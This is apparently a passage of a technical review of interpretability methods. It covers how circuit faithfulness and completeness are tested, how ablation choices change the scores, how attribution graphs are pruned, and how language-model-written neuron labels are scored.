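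The formal definition also has problems. Niels and Iván, researchers in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, built a toy network in which node A performs the task perfectly. Of two other nodes, one always outputs −1 and the other always outputs +1, so they cancel. If only one of them is present, the total is wrong and the score falls to zero.

The circuit that contains A and the +1 node isn't faithful, so it isn't complete either, because the completeness test reduces to a faithfulness test when K is the empty set. Removing the +1 node leaves A, which passes, so the circuit becomes complete by losing a component, although most people would take incompleteness to mean that something is missing. The simpler ratio avoids this particular problem. Ablating A and the +1 node destroys the behaviour, so the ratio gives that circuit the ideal completeness score of 0, and its fault shows up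 only as poor faithfulness.

In the same network, as in Hadad and colleagues' XOR example, removing one component at a time isn't enough to test for minimality. The circuit containing all three nodes passes this test, even though A alone is sufficient. If a researcher merges the −1 and +1 nodes, the resulting two-node circuit is not minimal, because the merged node has no effect. So whether a circuit counts as minimal can depend on how finely the researcher divides the network.

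Niels and Iván also point out that the completeness test requires a circuit to include every backup head, and they see arguments for and against this. These heads act only when other heads are damaged, so an explanation of how GPT-2 small normally predicts "Mary" could reasonably leave them out, but anyone trying to remove the behaviour would need to know about them.

### Statistical tests as a pass mark

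None of these measures comes with an obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the usual cut-offs with statistical tests of three ideal properties:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. The test allows the probability to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
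- **Independence:** After ablation of the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** Every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one. To get a baseline, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges and record the change in score. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. An edge in the original circuit fails if its effect clearly falls short of the top tenth of these changes.

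The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights were compiled from known programs. A third, the induction circuit, continues repeated text. For example, if "Dursley" has already appeared, it completes a second "Durs" with "ley". The other three were for Python documentation, the Mary-and-John task and the Greater-Than task.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
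|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary-and-John | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The only two circuits from a full-sized trained language model, GPT-2 small, failed every test. Neither was close to minimal. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit without reducing faithfulness, and about 20% of the edges in the Mary-and-John circuit with little effect.

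But Shi and colleagues also ran a more lenient test, comparing each circuit with 100 random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. So a circuit can capture something real about a model even if it falls well short of the ideal.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if the data don't show a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests miss one. A test with fewer prompts is less likely to detect a violation, so someone who used these tests as a stopping rule could stop sooner just by collecting less data.

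In the lenient tests, removing the Mary-and-John or Greater-Than circuit with resample ablation changed the score more than removing the entire model did. This is possible because replacing every signal gives the model's normal output on the corrupted prompt, while replacing only some of them mixes signals from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from ablating a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, which is a reason not to rely on the completeness ratio alone.

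### How the ablation changes the score

Faithfulness scores are sensitive to the ablation method. Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by mean-ablating whole components at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues re-tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods, ablating edges instead of components gave substantially higher scores. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every token position than at particular ones. Some versions produced scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, which ablated edges at particular positions, had a median score well over 100%. With a target of 90%, this circuit would fail under the original method and pass under others.

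Even the order of averaging can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100% of the score. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher results on the real circuit.

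Averages can also hide large errors on individual prompts, because overshoots and undershoots may cancel out. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variation as well as a good average.

Even when a model's mechanism is known, which circuit counts as correct can depend on the ablation used. Miller and colleagues looked at a transformer compiled to report, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge appears unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it, so the edge appears essential. Conmy and colleagues had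 treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one and scored their algorithms against it. Because the algorithms used resample ablation, they seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the resample version as the correct answer, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that the ablation helps define the task. If the circuit has to explain how the model determines each token's position, the edge belongs in it. A faithfulness threshold therefore means little unless researchers also state which ablation they used and why.

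### When the better circuit gets the lower score

Using one ablation method would make scores comparable, but the scores could still rank circuits in the wrong order. In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared only circuits of equal size, so that a larger circuit couldn't score higher merely by keeping more of the model.

For each circuit, they measured faithfulness F as the negative of the KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts. They measured behaviour Q on 100 other prompts, usually as the share of answers that matched the full model's. For Greater-Than, Q was the share of answers that gave a valid later year. If B is the circuit with better behaviour and W is the worse one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

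Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

For example, suppose B matches the model's answer on 95% of new prompts and W on 90%, but the KL divergence is 0.30 for B and 0.25 for W. A researcher who chooses by faithfulness will pick W.

Geng and colleagues first tested faithfulness without a discovery algorithm, by swapping some components of known circuits for others while keeping the size fixed. Four of the circuits came from trained language models, and ten came from smaller models with built-in mechanisms. With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits in the language models. With zero ablation, the rate for Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. In those misranked pairs, the behaviour of the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. In two of the smaller models, zero ablation misranked about 70% of pairs, so choosing the lower-scoring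 circuit would have been right more often than choosing the higher-scoring one.

They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on the four language-model tasks, with the average loss in behaviour among those pairs in brackets.

| Method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
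|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of circuit pairs, but a mistake typically made a difference of at most about two percentage points. Many of the misranked pairs were circuits of similar quality. Changing the metric had little effect. Across all four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and the difference in probabilities 17.6%.

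Geng and colleagues trace the problem to what they call context distortion. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the signals that reach its components, which may then behave differently than they do in the intact model. One circuit can score higher than another because the replacement signals disrupt it less, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the behaviour differed by at least 0.5 percentage points and the misranking also appeared on the held-out prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside them. In 96 of the 100 cases, some choice of which signals to restore reversed the ranking. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

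This is good evidence that the replacement signals affect the ranking. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, but luck is a less likely explanation because each successful choice also had to work on held-out prompts. Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits, because the restored signals may give a circuit information that it couldn't have computed itself.

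The held-out measure, Q, is also limited because it tests each circuit only with resample ablation. A "better" circuit is therefore one that more closely matches the model's answers when activations from other prompts replace those outside the circuit. The high misranking rates for mean and zero ablation may partly reflect disagreement between ablation methods, not errors by the faithfulness score, F. The resample figures are easier to interpret because F and Q use the same ablation, but F compares whole probability distributions while Q compares answers, and a circuit can give the right answers without using the model's mechanism. Still, given the resample results, a small lead in KL divergence is a weak reason to publish one circuit over another of the same size.

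## How attribution graphs are cut down for reading

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, in finer detail than circuit discovery, which usually explains how a model performs a task across many prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Anthropic uses. Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers have to decide how much to remove to make it readable.

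### What the graph contains

Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes each MLP's input and predicts the outputs of that MLP and all later ones, using a few active latents, which they call features. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder to get a "replacement model". The best one for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

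To study a particular prompt, researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed, as a fixed correction at each layer and token. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token reads from the others. The outputs then match the original model's exactly.

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the likely next tokens. An edge's weight is the direct effect of one node on another, and a feature's total input is the sum of the weights on the edges leading into it. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a researcher can't trace a path back beyond one.

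One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the word's first letter, and the paths meet at features that promote "DAG".

### Adding up influence along paths

Before pruning, Ameisen and colleagues work out how much each node influences the output, including through other nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. This gives a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

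B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Take a graph with a token T, a feature F and an output O. The edge weights are 4 from T to F, −1 from T to O, and 3 from F to O. After rescaling, A is:

| Target | From T | From F | From O |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| O | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

The only two-step path runs from T through F to O, with a strength of 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. B is therefore the same as A except that T's influence on O rises from 0.25 to 1.00. Because the calculation ignores signs, it measures how much a node matters but not whether it raises or lowers the output. When Ameisen and colleagues checked the calculation by ablating features on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

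### The completeness and replacement scores

Anthropic's graph completeness score is used alongside a stricter replacement score, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output through features alone.

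Suppose the example also has an error node, E. F now gets 0.8 of its input from T and 0.2 from E, while O gets 0.7 from F, 0.2 from T and 0.1 from E. The replacement score is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens. That share is 0.9 for O and 0.8 for F, with weights of 1 and 0.7, so the score is (0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) / 1.7 = 0.86.

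The replacement score falls as chains get longer because errors compound at each step. If every node in a chain gets a tenth of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 however long the chain is, while replacement is 0.81 after two steps and 0.53 after six. Per-layer transcoders each predict only one MLP's output, so they tend to produce longer chains. This probably explains why, on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the cross-layer graph, even though completeness was similar (0.78 and 0.80).

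Newer designs still rely a lot on error nodes. The best transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) had an average completeness score of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts.

An explanation can also score high and still have a gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, picks "(B) 1945" when a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. That step happens in the attention patterns, which the method freezes, and neither score counts the omission as an error. The gap is obvious when the model refuses a request for malware written in scrambled letters, because almost every node on the scrambled tokens is an error node and nobody can trace where the refusal came from.

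### Choosing where to prune

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then do the same for the remaining edges, with a threshold of 98%. When they score the pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. Removing F from the example would reduce both scores to 0.2, because only the direct edge from T to O would be left.

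The table shows the effect of the node threshold on the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The last column, calculated from the paper's numbers, shows how much completeness falls from the row above.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Graph completeness | Loss per 100 nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | – |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
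| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Each cut loses more fidelity per node removed than the last, but these numbers don't show that 0.8 is the right place to stop. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph small enough to interpret. The thresholds are defined in terms of fidelity, but the main constraint on them is how much a person can read.

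Other researchers can easily end up with the same thresholds. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method that lets users set both thresholds. A packaged version defaults to 0.8 and 0.98 for every model and caps the number of features at 7,500.

Some researchers limit how much computation they spend on a graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces graphs in image-generating models, where a full graph could need more than 10,000 backward passes. It expands the most influential features first and stops after a fixed number of passes. It puts features it has found but not traced into a special kind of error node.

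*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) keeps a fixed number of features, K, and concentrates on circuits of up to 200 features because people can interpret them. The choice of ranking method matters at this size, but the main methods perform about equally well from about 400 features. Ranking features by ablating them one at a time, as ACDC does with edges, works badly in these graphs because other features compensate and most ablations have no effect. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, only about 185 features per circuit had any measurable effect, so the method ranked the rest at random.

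### The diagram that readers see

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues then group similar features into "supernodes" by hand. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers combine them into one box because only the word's first letter, D, matters here. The final diagram shows only the boxes and arrows that the researchers find most noteworthy.

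The researchers deliberately don't score these simplified diagrams for completeness, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features indicating that a prompt is a maths problem. Leaving those parts out is defensible if the question is why the model answered 95 rather than another number. But the published completeness scores are for a much larger graph than the one in the diagram.

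Researchers test the diagrams by changing the features and checking the results. Haiku normally answers "36+59=" with 95, but when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98. Only the last digit changed, as the diagram's separate paths for magnitude and final digit would suggest.

Researchers can score finished diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a method that groups features automatically and counts everything outside the groups as unexplained. An accompanying post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, reports average scores of 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement on two circuits about capital cities. The method keeps features until they account for 95% of the total influence, so its circuits are less selective than Anthropic's diagrams.

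### Keeping the edges that survive every setting

If no threshold is clearly right, a researcher can try several and see what stays the same. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, prunes one attribution graph under B different settings and gives each edge a stability score:

s(e) = (number of settings that keep edge e) / B

Edges with a score of 1 form the "core", or consensus circuit. Parekh calls the other edges "contingent" if at least half of the settings keep them and "noise" if fewer do. The extra computation takes about 0.19 seconds per graph.

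The settings must not be nested. In a nested set, each setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps. If a strict setting keeps edges a and b, a medium one also keeps c, and a loose one also keeps c and d, the consensus is a and b, which the strict setting would have found on its own. Parekh avoids this by moving the node and edge thresholds in opposite directions. A node threshold of 0.6 with an edge threshold of 0.99 keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, while 0.9 with 0.95 keeps more nodes but only their stronger edges. If one setting keeps a, b and c and the other keeps a, c and d, the consensus is a and c, which neither setting produces alone.

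Parekh tested nine such settings on 50 prompts for Gemma 2 2B and 20 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The circuits differed a lot, with an average Jaccard similarity (the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either) of 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. At a similarity of 0.33, two circuits of 100 edges each would share only about 50.

The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of the circuits from all settings. They retained 81% of the influence for Gemma and 89% for Llama. Influence here is the sum of absolute edge weights, so these percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's completeness scores.

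In a separate example, a core of 61 nodes and 625 edges retained 78%, and reaching 96% took 36,350 edges. That core came from three nested settings, so it is the strictest setting's circuit, but the example shows how many more edges the last part of an explanation can require.

Parekh also tested whether the core causally affects the output by replacing its nodes' activations, on 20 prompts, with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence. Replacing the activations of every node in the union moved it by 34.2, so the core alone produced 57% of that shift.

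The evidence on retained influence is weaker. On 37 of 50 Gemma prompts, the consensus of nine settings retained more influence than an equal number of edges drawn at random from the union. With five settings, it did so on only 20. The best single setting for each prompt retained more influence than the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama prompts. Parekh says that nobody would know the best setting in advance, but a researcher could calculate retained influence from the graph for all nine settings and compare them.

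The better argument for the consensus is that its edges don't depend on one choice of threshold. But they still depend on which settings Parekh included, and different settings could produce a different consensus. The tests also cover only short factual prompts and models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

### Neurons or learned features

The size of a graph also depends on what counts as a node. Cross-layer transcoders can combine steps that the model performs separately. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it doesn't show a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. If the model works that way, the shorter graph is less accurate.

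Using the model's own neurons would avoid training a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues tried this by setting every neuron below a certain activation to zero, but both kinds of transcoder did much better than the neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that the natural comparison would keep all the neurons and select the ones with the most influence on the output, as a tracing method does with features.

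Circuits made of neurons selected this way were about as small and faithful as circuits made of SAE latents. Earlier researchers had often treated the MLP's outputs as its neurons. Using the activations inside the MLP instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAE circuits.

The two results don't directly contradict each other. Ameisen and colleagues scored graphs of single prompts against cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, while Arora and colleagues measured faithfulness and circuit completeness on a grammar task against SAEs. But given the second result, we can't tell from the poor performance of thresholded neurons whether learned features are necessary.

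Even a sparse neuron circuit can be too large to read. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues kept neurons responsible for at least 0.5% of the output score, which left 257. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups. A circuit with few neurons can also have many edges. On the grammar task, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

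Later work has strengthened the case for neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised "expert" blocks, and found that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

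inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model therefore looks simpler by one measure and 20 times more complicated by the other.

Those neurons have to support predictions on any text, so there are far more of them than in a circuit that explains one behaviour. Their number also isn't comparable with the average of 235 features per token in Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku. That transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and in an attribution graph everything it misses at one layer and token becomes a single error node. Arora and colleagues' SAE circuits could also include an error term as one node. A graph of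 learned features can therefore look smaller than a neuron graph partly because one node can hold a lot of unexplained computation.

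## When a neuron's label is accepted

A graph of neurons or features is readable only if its nodes have labels. Because one model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, researchers use language models to write most of the labels and a score to judge whether each label is good enough.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Their method has three steps:

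1. Show GPT-4 passages on which the neuron fires strongly and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
2. Give GPT-4 the description and some passages, without the real activations, and ask it to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted activations, p, and the real ones, a:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

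Here ā and p̄ are averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 labels, covering about 0.3% of the neurons, scored at least 0.8 and that the "vast majority" scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and then revised the label based on how the neuron responded to them.

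Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two tests that use less and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model reads whole passages and picks out those that fit the label. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the label describes them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports results on both tests as an AUC, the probability that a positive example gets a higher rating than a negative one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

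In generation, a model writes new text or draws new images to fit the label, and researchers check whether the neuron fires on them.

### When the search for a better label ends

The simplest rule is to keep the first label. In *Sparse Transformer*, GPT-4o-mini writes one label from a neuron's strongest examples, then uses it to sort 20 new passages by whether the neuron fires on them, which it does on half. Average accuracy was 86.6% over 100 neurons, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The researchers use the score to compare models and don't revise labels that score badly.

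Someone who wants to use the labels could set a minimum score, but a minimum of 0.8 would have left nearly all of GPT-2's neurons unlabelled in 2023. Limited time and money can also end the work. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) scored every neuron in only one of their models for this reason.

Other researchers limit how many rounds they spend refining each label. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o drafts a description of a neuron and splits it into separate conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups the similar ones. For each group, GPT-4o uses the earlier labels and their scores to write eight new candidates and keeps the best, repeating this for up to five rounds. Refinement raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 in the three language models tested.

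Liu and colleagues settled on five rounds because the scores had nearly levelled off by then. They tracked only 20 neurons, five in each of four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and didn't measure what a sixth round would have added. They also plotted averages, which can look flat while individual labels are still improving. Five rounds is a reasonable default for similar neurons in that model, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

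A label can still be incomplete when its score stops improving. After refinement, the average correlations were between 0.39 and 0.66. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction can explain, here roughly 15% to 44%. Most of the variation in the neurons' activity was therefore still unexplained when the search had almost stopped finding better labels.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels neurons in image models over repeated rounds. In each round, a language model suggests a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. The default is ten rounds, followed by an attempt to summarise the three best concepts. In a 20-round test, scores rose quickly until about round five, steadily until about round 15, and only slightly after that, so the default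 stops while labels are still improving. Language models may behave differently, but running several more rounds after scores plateau would show whether the plateau lasts.

More rounds don't necessarily make a label broader, either. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". The summary, "table-based exercise", covered more of what the neuron responds to but scored lower, because concepts score higher the more strongly they make the neuron fire. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that when a neuron responds to several concepts, the search may explore only one of them.

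A length limit can also determine what a label leaves out. Bills and colleagues asked for short descriptions, and OpenAI notes that some neurons may be impossible to describe briefly. Compositional labels combine simpler concepts, as in "water OR river", an example from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). The natural limit for these labels is the number of concepts.

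Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 tokens in a collection of text: 700 legal terms, 150 cooking terms, 100 place names and 50 words with nothing in common. A label can cover at most 70% of the firings with one concept, 85% with two and 95% with three. A researcher who limits labels to one concept would report a legal neuron, while a researcher who allows three would report that the same neuron appears to respond to several unrelated concepts.

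### Labels that fit only the strongest firings

Suppose this neuron's 20 strongest firings are all on legal terms. A language model that sees only those examples will label it "legal terms". The label fits all 20 but misses 300 of the neuron's 1,000 firings.

The firings included in a detection test determine whether it reveals the problem. Suppose the neuron's activation averages 6 on the legal terms and 2 on the other words it fires on. Suppose also that the test uses equal numbers of active and silent tokens, and that the scorer makes no mistakes on the silent ones.

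| Choice of active examples | Share that fits the label | Expected detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest | 100% | 100% |
| Random, in proportion to activation | 87.5% | 94% |
| Random, with every firing equally likely | 70% | 85% |

If the pass mark is 90%, the label should pass on the first two samples and fail on the third. *Sparse Transformer* samples in proportion to activation, so its test includes some weaker firings but still favours strong ones.

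A small sample can also let the label pass by luck. If the test draws ten firings with equal probability, along with ten silent tokens, at least eight of the firings will be legal terms about 38% of the time. The label is then right for at least 18 of the 20 tokens and passes. With 100 of each, it would pass less than 2% of the time. Taking equal numbers of strong, medium and weak firings would also make the result depend less on luck.

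Randomly chosen silent examples can also fail to show that a label is too broad. Suppose the collection has a million tokens, including 10,000 legal terms, and the neuron doesn't fire on 9,300 of those terms. The label is far too broad, but ten silent tokens drawn at random would include one of those 9,300 terms only about 9% of the time. A better test would deliberately include legal terms on which the neuron is silent.

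Studies of real labels have found both kinds of problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores were significantly lower on randomly chosen text than on a mixture of random text and the strongest examples, although SAE latents still did better than the alternatives. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether neurons fired on all the text that fitted their labels and on nothing else. Even GPT-4's most confident labels from the OpenAI project had high error rates, and the neurons had little causal effect on how the model handled the concepts in their labels.

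### Tests of the scores

Two measures help to separate these mistakes. Recall is the share of a neuron's firings that the label covers, and precision is the share of tokens fitting the label on which the neuron fires. "Legal terms" has a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.07. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.13, which is much less flattering than a detection accuracy of 85% or more.

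EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues that predicting activations, as Bills and colleagues did, favours recall over precision. If a feature fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, a model that predicts it will fire on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods for this kind of bias. They started with a correct label and a list of the inputs it fitted. In the missing-labels test, they removed about half of the list, as if the label were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random inputs until the list was about twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

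| Scoring method | Missing-labels test | Extra-labels test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, random inputs only | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

A method passed if it exceeded 90% on both tests and on versions of them with idealised neurons. Only five methods passed: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when half of the inputs were chosen from those that made the neuron fire most strongly, as in Bills and colleagues' method. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which researchers often use for detection and fuzzing, also failed. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to neurons that fire rarely, because a random sample then contains few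 inputs that would expose an overly broad label.

Tests based on generation have the opposite bias and can accept labels that are too narrow. If a neuron responds to all pets but is labeled "dogs", a model's drawings of dogs will still activate it strongly, and the test won't show that the label leaves out cats.

Oikarinen and colleagues say their tests are necessary but not sufficient. One limitation is that the missing-labels test removes inputs at random, while a label written from the strongest examples is more likely to miss the weak firings. A score that passes the tests can therefore still fail to reflect the cooking terms if the sample contains only strong firings.

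The choice of score made a large difference in *LINE*. Because AUC had failed these sanity checks, the researchers also measured the correlation between a neuron's activation on each image and how well the image fitted the label, as scored by a separate vision-language model. The average AUC was 0.95, but the average correlation was only about 0.05. *LINE* still had the highest average of the four labelling methods on both measures.

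An accurate label can also describe something that the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

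In the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones, while the gap was wider in the smaller models. The only version that scored near chance was a control that gave the same token a different random input vector each time it appeared.

The labels for the random networks may have been accurate, since many of those latents fired on only one or a few tokens, which is easy to describe. Latents in later layers were less tied to particular tokens in the trained models, but not in the random ones. A good fuzzing score therefore shows that a label matches when a latent fires, but not whether training produced the pattern. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models.

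In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) see a broader statistical problem. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. They argue that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives and report the uncertainty. For labels, one such test would be whether they score higher than labels for a random network, rather than higher than a fixed number.

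### Whether one label can be enough

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argues that most neurons do only one thing, which would make them easier to label. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles", because they can mean different things. From preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He says the 2023 OpenAI project, which he started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results come from different models, tools and definitions, so they don't show how much neurons themselves have changed.

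Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends partly on how many weak activations the analyst counts. For example, one neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. When he looks only at strong activations, in smaller samples, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. Under that approach, the invented neuron could count as a legal neuron, even though 30% of its firings have nothing to do with law.

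Strong firings may deserve more weight than weak ones. Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If the invented neuron's 300 weaker firings barely affect the model's output, a label that omits them may still be good enough to explain what the model does. Researchers could check this by ablating the neuron only on the tokens where it fires weakly. If the output changes, the label needs to cover those firings.

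Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write labels and found that these predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, so a label that is too broad could easily pass. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the label. The predicted activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

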